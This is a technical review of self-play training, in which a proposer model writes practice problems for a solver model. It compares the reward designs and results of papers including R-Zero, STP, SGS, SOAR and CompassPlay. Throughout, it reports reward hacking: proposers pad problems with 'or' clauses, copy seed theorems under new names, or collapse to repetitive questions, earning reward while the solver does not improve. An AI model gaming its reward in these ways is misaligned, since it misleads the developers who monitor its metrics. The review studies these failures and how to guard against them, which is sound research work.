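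A more practical limit is that this gate has to run the program. Whenever it can, Python can also supply the correct output, so a vote by the solver is unnecessary. For maths questions written in words, the closest equivalent is R-Zero's filter, which relies on the same votes as the reward.

### Asking more than one solver

Later systems use information from outside the solver's own vote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written problems and trains the solver on a mixture of human and synthetic problems of medium difficulty. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) changes how the proposer chooses what to write about but still rewards it based on the vote share, as R-Zero does.

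Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, poll three solvers instead of one. Two are the same Qwen3-4B model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each answers ten times and puts forward its most common answer. The proposer earns

min(m, 1 − m) + 0.5 × D − repetition penalty

where m is now the majority's share of all 30 answers and D measures disagreement between the three chosen answers. D is 0 if they all match, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all three differ.

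A second kind of model could expose errors that the first makes consistently. But the formula also rewards ambiguity. If half of each solver's answers to a clear question are right and the rest are scattered, the question earns 0.5. A question earns 0.83 if each solver always gives the same answer but no two solvers agree, although this could easily mean that the question is ambiguous. The solver's labels still come from a majority vote, and Selvendran and Zhang do not report how many were correct.

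The new method averaged 45.69 on three competition-maths benchmarks, compared with 44.35 for R-Zero, while accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems fell from 89.99 to 89.39. The new method also received an extra round of proposer training, which may explain part of the 1.34-point gain. The experiment covers a single round, and Selvendran and Zhang say they have not tested whether the method avoids collapse over several rounds.

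*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares one solver's accuracy with and without tools instead of adding more solvers. The proposer writes multiple-choice questions about images, together with its own answers. Its reward is the solver's accuracy with tools, such as Python code that crops an image, minus its accuracy without them. This handles ambiguity better than a vote does, because a tool seldom helps the solver choose between two readings of a question. A wrong answer from the proposer also earns little reward unless the tools lead the solver to the same mistake.

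After three rounds, the method led R-Zero by 1.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter one, according to the paper's overall averages. Those averages do not match the means of the seven benchmark scores listed beside them, which give leads of about 2.0 and 1.0. The method suits only tasks where tools make a difference, and it never checks the proposer's answers independently.

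### Training a judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge, a reward model that scores each answer separately. Unlike a vote, a judge can give an answer a low score even when every attempt produced it, and it can score essays and advice as well as mathematics. The proposer's reward increases as the solver's average score falls, so it is close to the pure-failure reward. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most.

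A fixed judge stops being useful once the solver's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart. J-Zero therefore trains the judge as well, using pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer the models build by splitting the task into parts should beat the solver's direct attempt.

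Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. The second assumption was wrong early on. The win rate of the answer built from parts was 21% in the first iteration and stayed below 50% through the third, then rose to between 70% and 80%. During those three iterations, most of these pairs trained the judge to prefer the worse answer.

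The system still outperformed R-Zero with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the comparison with a fixed judge shows where the gains came from:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

In this comparison, R-Zero peaked after two iterations, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. The version with a fixed judge kept up with J-Zero for three iterations and then levelled off, which supports training the judge.

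On checkable tasks, however, the fixed judge alone accounts for about 3.1 of J-Zero's 4.7-point lead over R-Zero. That judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems. J-Zero generates its tasks without outside data, as its title suggests, but its judge draws on a great deal of outside data about what a good answer looks like.

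## Problems that are solvable and hard but teach nothing

Many of the failures in the previous section arose because nothing could check the solver's answers. Formal mathematics avoids this problem. The solver, called a prover in this field, writes its proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so false statements cannot pass. Even so, a proposer can write problems that have valid proofs and the ideal solve rate but are useless for training.

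Suppose the proposer joins four long inequalities with "or", and only one of them always holds. Proving that one is enough, so a prover that can prove it but picks an inequality at random succeeds about a quarter of the time, close to the rate that *Absolute Zero* rewards most. The problem is true, solvable and hard, but the prover mostly practises finding the provable part of a cluttered statement.

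### Early theorem-proving loops

Minimo, a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues, learns to prove theorems starting only from axioms. Chen and Li say that it restricts the proposer to well-formed statements and uses the prover to guide a tree search for proofs. Minimo trained for only five rounds, in a simplified setting with a finite set of possible proof steps.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, moved the idea to a pre-trained language model and to practical proof languages, and ran it for about 50 rounds. They write that the longer run forced them to design the proposer's reward with more care, to keep the conjectures varied and relevant. Their proposer receives a theorem with its proof, plus a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The prover then makes 32 attempts at it. A conjecture enters the proposer's training data only if it meets three conditions:

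1. The prover succeeds at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
2. A successful proof uses the lemma that the proposer received.
3. The length of the shortest proof, divided by the length of the conjecture, is not in the lowest 20% of the conjectures that remain.

Dong and Ma call the last condition an *elegancy filter* and included it to discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals. The four inequalities joined by "or" would score badly on it because the statement is long and its proof can be short.

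Finally, the system gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements the prover has not yet proved. Dong and Ma argue that rewarding each conjecture separately could lead the proposer to repeat one kind. They therefore choose weights that bring the whole set of conjectures as close as possible to the set of unproved statements.

The prover could learn far more from the conjectures than from the original problems. At one checkpoint, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, whereas the prover found a proof for at least 47% of the conjectures. STP eventually proved 28.5% of the about 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because 13 of 20 unproved statements that Dong and Ma checked by hand were unprovable.

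One of Dong and Ma's example conjectures passes every filter but is still strange. It states that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 after division by x − 1 is at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight, but suggest that the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another conjecture generator, reports that STP's conjectures still tend to cluster on particular topics. The elegancy filter also removes a fixed share of conjectures, however many are artificially complex. If 80% of them were, it would remove at most a quarter of those.

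Both systems judge a conjecture mainly by how hard it is to prove. Another option is to judge it by whether it helps prove other results. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* also starts from axioms, but it extracts theorems that seem useful and reuses them as lemmas in later searches. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human-written problems.

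### Adding a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues define usefulness by a fixed goal of solving as many problems as possible from a set of 3,323. They started with a large collection of competition and textbook problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed the easy ones and any whose negation another prover could prove, since those had to be false. A language model then screened a random sample of 5,000 for other impossible problems, which left the final set.

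Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a *guide* that scores each proposed problem. The proposer, solver and guide are separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target problem that the solver has never solved, the proposer reads the problem and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
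3. The guide rates each proposed problem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less, and the proposer trains on its reward.

The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = solve-rate score × guide score

The solve-rate score is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The second exception is new compared with *Absolute Zero*. It excludes the easiest problems in each batch, however hard the batch is as a whole. The guide score is

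relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and complexity, which concerns the conclusion, from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole guide score to zero. The highest possible guide score is therefore 8. These invented ratings show how the two scores combine, before the system rescales the rewards within each batch:

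| Proposed problem | Solve rate | Solve-rate score | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lemma that helps with the target | 3/8 | 0.625 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4.4 |
| Ideal lemma, already fairly easy | 5/8 | 0.375 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 3.0 |
| Ideal lemma, never solved | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear problem unrelated to the target | 1/8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Long chain of unrelated "or" clauses | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

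Because the reward multiplies difficulty by the guide score, a problem with a guide score of zero earns nothing, however hard it is. But the rubric penalizes complexity much more than irrelevance. A clear but unrelated problem keeps half the maximum guide score, so a hard one can earn more than an ideal lemma that the solver finds fairly easy.

### What happened without the guide

Bailey and colleagues trained for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier work on self-play for language models. Their main measure was the share of target problems that the solver had solved at least once. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted an S-shaped curve to this share:

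R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of texts the models have generated, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness. SGS's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. After 200 rounds, SGS had also solved more of the target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, although the larger model had only four attempts per problem and SGS had made about 1,600.

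Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of these, but used 8 million generations. The comparison also favours SGS because a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them by luck.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Proposer sees the target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
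|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than "no guide", better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write the kind of problem described at the start of this section. The share of problems with an "or" in the conclusion rose to more than 80%, compared with under 10% in the target set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times as long as the target set's. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the target set's.

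Without a guide, the proposer did well by its own reward. It produced far more problems that counted as suitable for training the solver than full SGS did, but the extra practice did not help the solver with the targets. A developer who watched only the solve rates would have thought the curriculum was working.

The effect on the ceiling was modest, at about 1.6 percentage points. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, which is how much the fitted ceiling typically varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. If both ceilings varied that much independently, the difference between them would typically vary by about 1.6 points, as much as the effect itself. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, but the change in the problems is much clearer evidence than the ceilings.

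Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered more than the guide. The "no target" version also had no guide, so it should be compared with the "no guide" version, which did substantially better. The "no target" prompt asked only for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and the proposer learned to write many difficult problems that did not help with the targets.

### Why not leave the proposer alone?

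A proposer that never trains cannot learn to exploit its reward. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses such a proposer when it trains on variants of a problem it is trying to solve. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed Gemini model writes those variants.

In their own test, the frozen proposer could still write new problems, but they were of the same general kind and difficulty, and the solver soon mastered most of them. The number of problems suitable for training fell each round, and training came to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. Even the proposer that drifted into long chains of "or" clauses led to a higher solve rate than the frozen one.

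That result comes from a 7-billion-parameter proposer. A larger model such as Gemini can presumably write a wider range of problems, so AlphaProof's solver may take much longer to exhaust them. Bailey and colleagues did not vary the model's size.

### A solver that is too consistent

The proposer can also lose its reward because of how the solver learns. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares the attempts in a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, meaning it wrote nearly the same proof each time it attempted a problem. Its eight attempts then usually all succeeded or all failed, and the proposer gets no reward in either case.

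Two solvers can each succeed on half of all attempts and still give the proposer very different scores. Suppose one has a success probability of 0.5 on every problem, and the other has a probability of 0.99 on half the problems and 0.01 on the rest. With eight attempts per problem, and ignoring the rule about the easiest 30%, the proposer's average solve-rate score is 0.50 with the first solver and 0.04 with the second. The second solver gives the proposer almost no information about which problems are of medium difficulty.

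When SGS used CISPO, the proposer failed to learn, and SGS levelled off at essentially the same point as CISPO without proposed problems. The main experiment used a simpler rule that trains only on correct proofs of harder problems, and the solver's entropy stayed stable. The proposed problems seem to have helped keep it stable, because entropy declined when the same rule trained a solver on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could work with an added entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

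### Could the proposer game the guide?

A proposer that exploits the solve rate might also learn to exploit the guide. The guide stays fixed, so if it rates some type of useless problem highly, it will keep doing so. Chu and colleagues found with J-Zero that a fixed judge can stop being useful as the other models improve.

Several features of SGS limit the risk. The guide's scores were high from the beginning because the proposer's prompt already specifies simple, relevant lemmas. Raising them further could add little to the proposer's reward, and most of the increase in that reward came from the solve-rate score. The reward is also the product of the two scores, so it falls to zero if either one does.

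Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems that the proposer wrote, and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they noticed. This probably explains why the rubric is so specific about "or" clauses. The rubric may offer less protection against flaws that did not appear in the trial.

The higher solve rate on the targets is better evidence that the guide worked than the guide's scores or the form of the conclusions, because the guide does not affect which proofs Lean accepts. Stable guide scores alone cannot show that it worked, since a proposer that exploited the guide's flaws would also score well. Short conclusions with few "or" clauses cannot show it either, because the guide rewards them directly.

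Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 target problems that the solver managed to solve. As it got closer to solving each one, the related problems were more often suitable for training. They point out that we would expect this if the related problems were helping. But a solver improving for any other reason would also start to solve the related problems before the harder target.

They expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes an intermediate problem helpful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on results, with high scores for problems after which the solver quickly solved the target.

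SGS also outperformed STP on the same 3,323 problems, though only after about a million generations. Dong and Ma co-wrote both papers, so a careless test of STP is unlikely. STP's proposer starts from theorems that the prover has already proved, while SGS's starts from problems that the solver has not solved. This difference fits the ablations well, though the two methods also differ in many other ways.

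### New questions that repeat old ones

SGS prompts for one problem per unsolved target, so the targets supply some variety. R-Zero's proposer has no list of targets, and its questions can narrow to a few kinds, a failure known as *diversity collapse*. R-Zero penalises similar questions, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that repetition increased even while this penalty went down. The paper calls this a *diversity illusion* and gives two reasons for it.

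The penalty for similar questions compares them only within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also measures similarity by shared wording, so it can miss questions that require the same calculation but have few words in common, such as one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels.

R-Diverse addresses the wording problem by translating each question into a short Python program with generic variable names. A second model converts the programs into vectors, and the system measures how close those vectors are. To discourage old questions, it keeps the vectors from earlier rounds and subtracts a further penalty from the proposer's reward:

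0.5 × max(0, closest match − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average match − 0.25)

The first term discourages copies of a single old question, and the second discourages questions from areas the proposer has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that the solver does not forget them.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. In R-Diverse, it fell from 59% to 53%. The questions stayed at the target difficulty, with the solver answering 47% to 51% of each new round correctly.

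With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average maths score had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to the untrained model's level. R-Diverse was still improving at that point and reached 52.6. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds lowered its score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) leaves R-Zero's reward for the proposer unchanged but limits the words the proposer can use. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens, the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text, except for a few that the format requires. The proposer cannot settle on one template, because some of the tokens it needs will often be unavailable.

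Without this change, the questions collapsed towards easy ones, mostly between the first and second rounds. The solver's estimated average accuracy on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter one. R-Zero rejects questions with estimated accuracy above 0.7 as too easy, so by the last round only 6.4% of the larger model's questions fell within the accepted range. The reward favours an estimated accuracy of 0.5, so the proposer's incentive alone does not explain the shift. Part of the rise may have come from the solver, whose answers tend to agree more after training.

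The collapse showed up in measures based on meaning and in *epiplexity*, the estimate of learnable structure that Liu, Qi and colleagues had applied to self-play. Measures of shared wording stayed flat throughout.

Blocking 25% of the tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter model's final average on six maths benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. Some individual scores are very uncertain; on one competition benchmark, the baseline averaged 40.8 with a standard error of 7.7. For the smaller model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the models differ because a larger model has more alternative ways to phrase a question.

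More varied questions could also include more nonsense, so Dineen and colleagues checked them with other models. With blocking, the proposer's answers were correct about 7% less often. But many more of its questions had a suitable difficulty, and the last round contained 325 usable questions with correct answers, versus 163 for the baseline. When the researchers trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on only verified questions, it averaged 41.3 with the more varied set and 38.2 with the baseline set. The larger number of correct questions may explain some of that gap.

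The method lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Dineen and colleagues believe that the questions' difficulty was already poorly matched to the solver and that the added variety made the mismatch worse.

### A small supply of human examples

R-Few, the system that Yu, Liang and colleagues describe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, gets variety from outside the model. It uses roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 from the web. The proposer sees zero to five of these questions each time it writes a new one. Prompts with no examples leave it free to explore.

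Yu and colleagues compared the questions generated by R-Few and R-Zero over the course of training. The variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It recovered only as the questions became extremely long, and longer texts tend to contain more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length and regard it as the proposer exploiting its reward. R-Few's questions became harder too, but their length and variety stayed steady.

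With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few averaged 55.1 using 1% of the human questions and 56.7 using 5%, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. A model trained on all the human questions scored 56.0. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few scored 50.7 using 5% of the questions, well below the 54.3 from training on all of them.

The solver also trains directly on the human questions, with double weight, so these gains do not come from the proposer alone. A model trained only on the same 5% would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one. Training the proposer did help. Without that training, the average maths score fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in the results table, although the paper's text gives the drop as 1.9 points.

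All three methods build on R-Zero, and all three papers tested an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model:

| Method | Untrained model | R-Zero | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 49.2 | 54.7 | 56.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout | 38.9 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| R-Few, with 5% of the human questions | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

The averages in the table cover different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Dineen and colleagues also changed R-Zero by training the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of a majority vote, and they ran it for five rounds instead of three. These changes may explain why R-Zero gained only 0.5 points in their experiment, compared with 5.5 in the R-Diverse paper. Vocabulary dropout shows the largest improvement over R-Zero, but it was compared with the weakest version of R-Zero.

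## Paying the proposer for the solver's improvement

Solve rates, votes and guide scores are indirect evidence of how much a task will improve the solver. A *learning-progress reward* depends on the improvement itself, so the proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that make the solver better. A system can measure that improvement by training the solver on the tasks, or estimate it with less computation.

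### From surprise to progress

The idea comes from research on artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, reviews several versions of his own. The first, from 1990, rewarded an agent for observations that it predicted badly. This encourages exploration, but white noise on a screen stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent could earn reward forever without learning anything. The 1991 version rewarded a fall in prediction error instead. Some invented errors show the difference:

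| What the agent watches | Error at first | Error after practice | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar but regular pattern | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 at first | 0.5 |

For a proposer, the dark room corresponds to a task the solver has already mastered, and the noise to a task it can't solve. The proposer gets no reward for either, and nobody has to choose a target solve rate.

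If an agent is rewarded whenever its error drops from one situation to the next, it can earn reward without learning anything, for example by turning from a noisy screen to a dark wall. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes a variant that avoids this by comparing errors between similar situations instead of successive ones.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, credit Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) for the notion of learning progress and use it to choose tasks for a separate student. Their teacher picks tasks from a fixed list rather than inventing them. Its reward for a task is the student's current score minus the score from the last time the student practised that task. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the first, so a teacher that maximised the total would maximise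 the student's final performance.

In practice, the teacher favoured tasks with the largest *absolute* change in score, so that the student would also return to tasks it was forgetting. This works as a simple rule for picking tasks, but it would be a risky reward for a trained proposer, which could earn reward indefinitely by making the solver forget and relearn. If a score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then recovers, for example, the absolute changes add up to 0.8, while the signed changes add up to zero.

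The method beat the best hand-made curriculum at teaching a network to add nine-digit numbers. But when the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, choosing tasks at random did nearly as well. The method matched a hand-tuned curriculum in a Minecraft maze that the student could not learn by direct practice.

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) identifies two weaknesses in choosing tasks by the student's progress. Scores on a nearly mastered task still change slightly, so the teacher can assign it more practice than a task the student has not started to learn. If the student scores zero on every task, there is no progress to measure and the teacher has no basis for choosing a task. The paper's remedy requires knowing in advance which tasks prepare the student for which others.

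A third problem arises once the proposer can invent tasks. If the system measures improvement on the proposed task itself, memorising counts as progress. A solver that memorises whether one digit of pi is even raises its success rate from 0.5 to 1, and the proposer can then propose the next digit. The system therefore has to measure improvement on problems the proposer did not write.

### SOAR: training copies of the solver

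In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) took the most direct approach to rewarding the proposer for the solver's improvement. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt competition problems from the MATH and HARP collections 128 times each and kept only those it never solved. They used half of these, 359 from MATH and 714 from HARP, as reference problems for training and the other half as the test set.

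Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a teacher (the proposer) and a student (the solver). Each step works as follows:

1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 questions, with its own answers. It never sees the reference problems, and nothing checks its answers.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on the questions for ten short updates.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the reference problems. The set's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the accuracy of the student before this training.
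4. The teacher learns from the rewards, with all 64 questions in a set receiving the same one. The trained copies are then normally discarded.

When the average reward over recent steps exceeds 0.01, one of the copies trained on the best set becomes the new student, and SOAR saves that set. Later questions have to help a more capable student. The 0.01 threshold is low, since with 64 reference problems it amounts to about two more correct answers in every three evaluations. Averaging over copies and steps makes such a small gain detectable.

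To test the saved questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh student on them together with the hard reference problems. The table gives pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, on the unseen half of the hard problems:

| Training questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems and 128 from a solve-rate teacher | 14.1% | 9.6% |
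| Hard problems and 128 from SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's saved questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The original model scores above zero because it gets fresh random attempts. Sundaram and colleagues report gains of 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP over training on the hard problems alone. The student still fails most of the time. With a single attempt, its success rate on the MATH problems rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

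The saved questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that was not used in SOAR's training. Pass@32 on OlympiadBench was 6.9% after training on its hard problems alone, 10.6% with the questions saved from the MATH runs and 12.0% with those from the HARP runs. The teacher is therefore unlikely to have found only questions suited to one reference set.

### Comparing SOAR with a solve-rate reward

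The solve-rate teacher in the table received the same reward as in *Absolute Zero*: 1 − s, or zero for unsolved questions. Sundaram and colleagues trained three such teachers. Students learned well from some of them, but one teacher's questions produced little or no progress on any of the three collections. Results were much more consistent across SOAR's four teachers for each collection.

The questions also differed in variety and correctness. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct concepts a set of questions covers, here among 128 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each question was well posed and whether the teacher's answer was right:

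| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Solve-rate teacher | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's trained teachers | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's saved questions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Only about a third of the most useful questions had correct answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model stuck on hard problems, a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. But the comparison doesn't isolate correctness, because the solve-rate teacher's questions were also far less varied. A cleaner test would be to correct the answers to SOAR's questions and train another student on them.

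The student gets partial credit for putting its final answer in the required format, even when the answer is wrong, so part of the benefit could come from learning the format. But training on the hard problems alone gives the same credit and helped much less.

The comparison with the solve-rate teacher has two other weaknesses. To match SOAR, that teacher received one average reward for each set of 64 questions, although a solve-rate reward can normally score each question separately. Results also varied widely between runs; the standard deviation on MATH was 7.5 points for the solve-rate teacher and 3.7 for SOAR's.

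SOAR requires a lot of computation. A run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model of only 3 billion parameters. To check whether extra computation alone would explain the gains, Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of attempts per problem in training on the hard MATH problems. Pass@32 rose by only 2.8 points. That baseline probably still used much less computation than SOAR, because an ordinary training run took about 96 GPU-hours.

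Some questions from the untrained teacher worked as well as SOAR's best, so SOAR mainly helped the teacher write good questions more reliably. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, which suggests that writing useful practice questions and answering difficult ones are largely separate skills.

### CompassPlay: comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates how much training on a task would improve the solver, without doing that training. The estimate uses a *reference loss* L_ref, which is lower when the solver is more likely to produce the worked solutions to a set of reference problems.

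Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a verified solution. A small training step of size η changes the solver's parameters from θ to θ − ηg. The task's value is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

For a small step, the loss changes almost in a straight line, so its new value is approximately the old value minus η times the inner product of g and g_ref, where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. Substituting this gives

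U = η⟨g, g_ref⟩ + O(η²)

The last term stands for errors that shrink with the square of the step size. The first term is positive when learning the task moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with the reference problems.

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a task can score highly just by having a large gradient. CompassPlay divides by both lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

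reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Real gradients have billions of entries, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0):

| Task's gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| (0.008, 0.006) | 0.008 | 0.8 |

The solver has almost nothing left to learn from the task in the last row, but that task scores as well as the one in the first row, because the cosine ignores the size of the improvement. CompassPlay therefore still needs the solve rate, and gives the cosine reward only to tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts and wrong in others. Among these tasks, difficulty has no direct effect on the reward.

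The coding experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference problems were 32 maths problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver still trained only on code. These averages come from the last quarter of training:

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
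| None, with only the solver trained | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay's cosine | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than the solve-rate reward. Because the solve-rate reward did not improve mathematics scores, CompassPlay's 2.3-point lead over solver-only training is the more informative comparison there, though it relies on a single solver-only run.

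The coding gain is more certain than the mathematics gain. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points for coding and 1.8 for mathematics. CompassPlay's lead is also smaller at equal compute. At 69 GPU-hours, it was ahead by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours it was behind on both. CompassPlay also had the 32 worked solutions, which Absolute Zero lacked, and part of its gain in mathematics may come from having maths problems as the reference.

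The comparison with SOAR in *CompassPlay* provides little evidence about SOAR itself. No public code was available, so the researchers rebuilt the method with five changes and ran it once, for 20 steps instead of up to 200. The resulting model finished below its starting accuracy in both subjects.

### When the proposer copies its reference

In the theorem-proving version of CompassPlay, the proposer sees a *seed*, a theorem that the solver has already proved, and writes a new conjecture. This version has no outside solutions to use as a reference, so the reference gradient comes from the solver's own proof of the seed.

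The proposer can take a shortcut by repeating the seed under another name. The proof is then nearly the same, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and their cosine is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures shared more than 80% of their words and symbols with their seed. In an earlier check, at iteration 39, 77.5% were exact copies except for theorem and variable names.

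*CompassPlay* fixed this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty score:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct words and symbols that the conjecture and seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.98 and J = 0.95 earns only 0.05, while a related theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.3 earns 0.28. The share of near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 on.

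R-Diverse found that renaming things in maths questions can evade a measure of shared wording. Here, a check that ignored names found only 1% exact copies at iteration 40, though it would not catch a theorem that states the same fact in a different form.

With the novelty score, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under a solve-rate reward, and it reached 2,010 in 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each figure comes from one run, and 21 theorems is a small margin. Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the solver proved 13.6 more theorems with the full reward than with the solve-rate reward, 7.9 fewer with novelty alone, and 3.1 more with the cosine alone. Yet most of the conjectures generated under the cosine alone were near-copies. If near-copies can train the solver as well as real conjectures, the proposed tasks probably contributed little to the total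 under the solve-rate reward.

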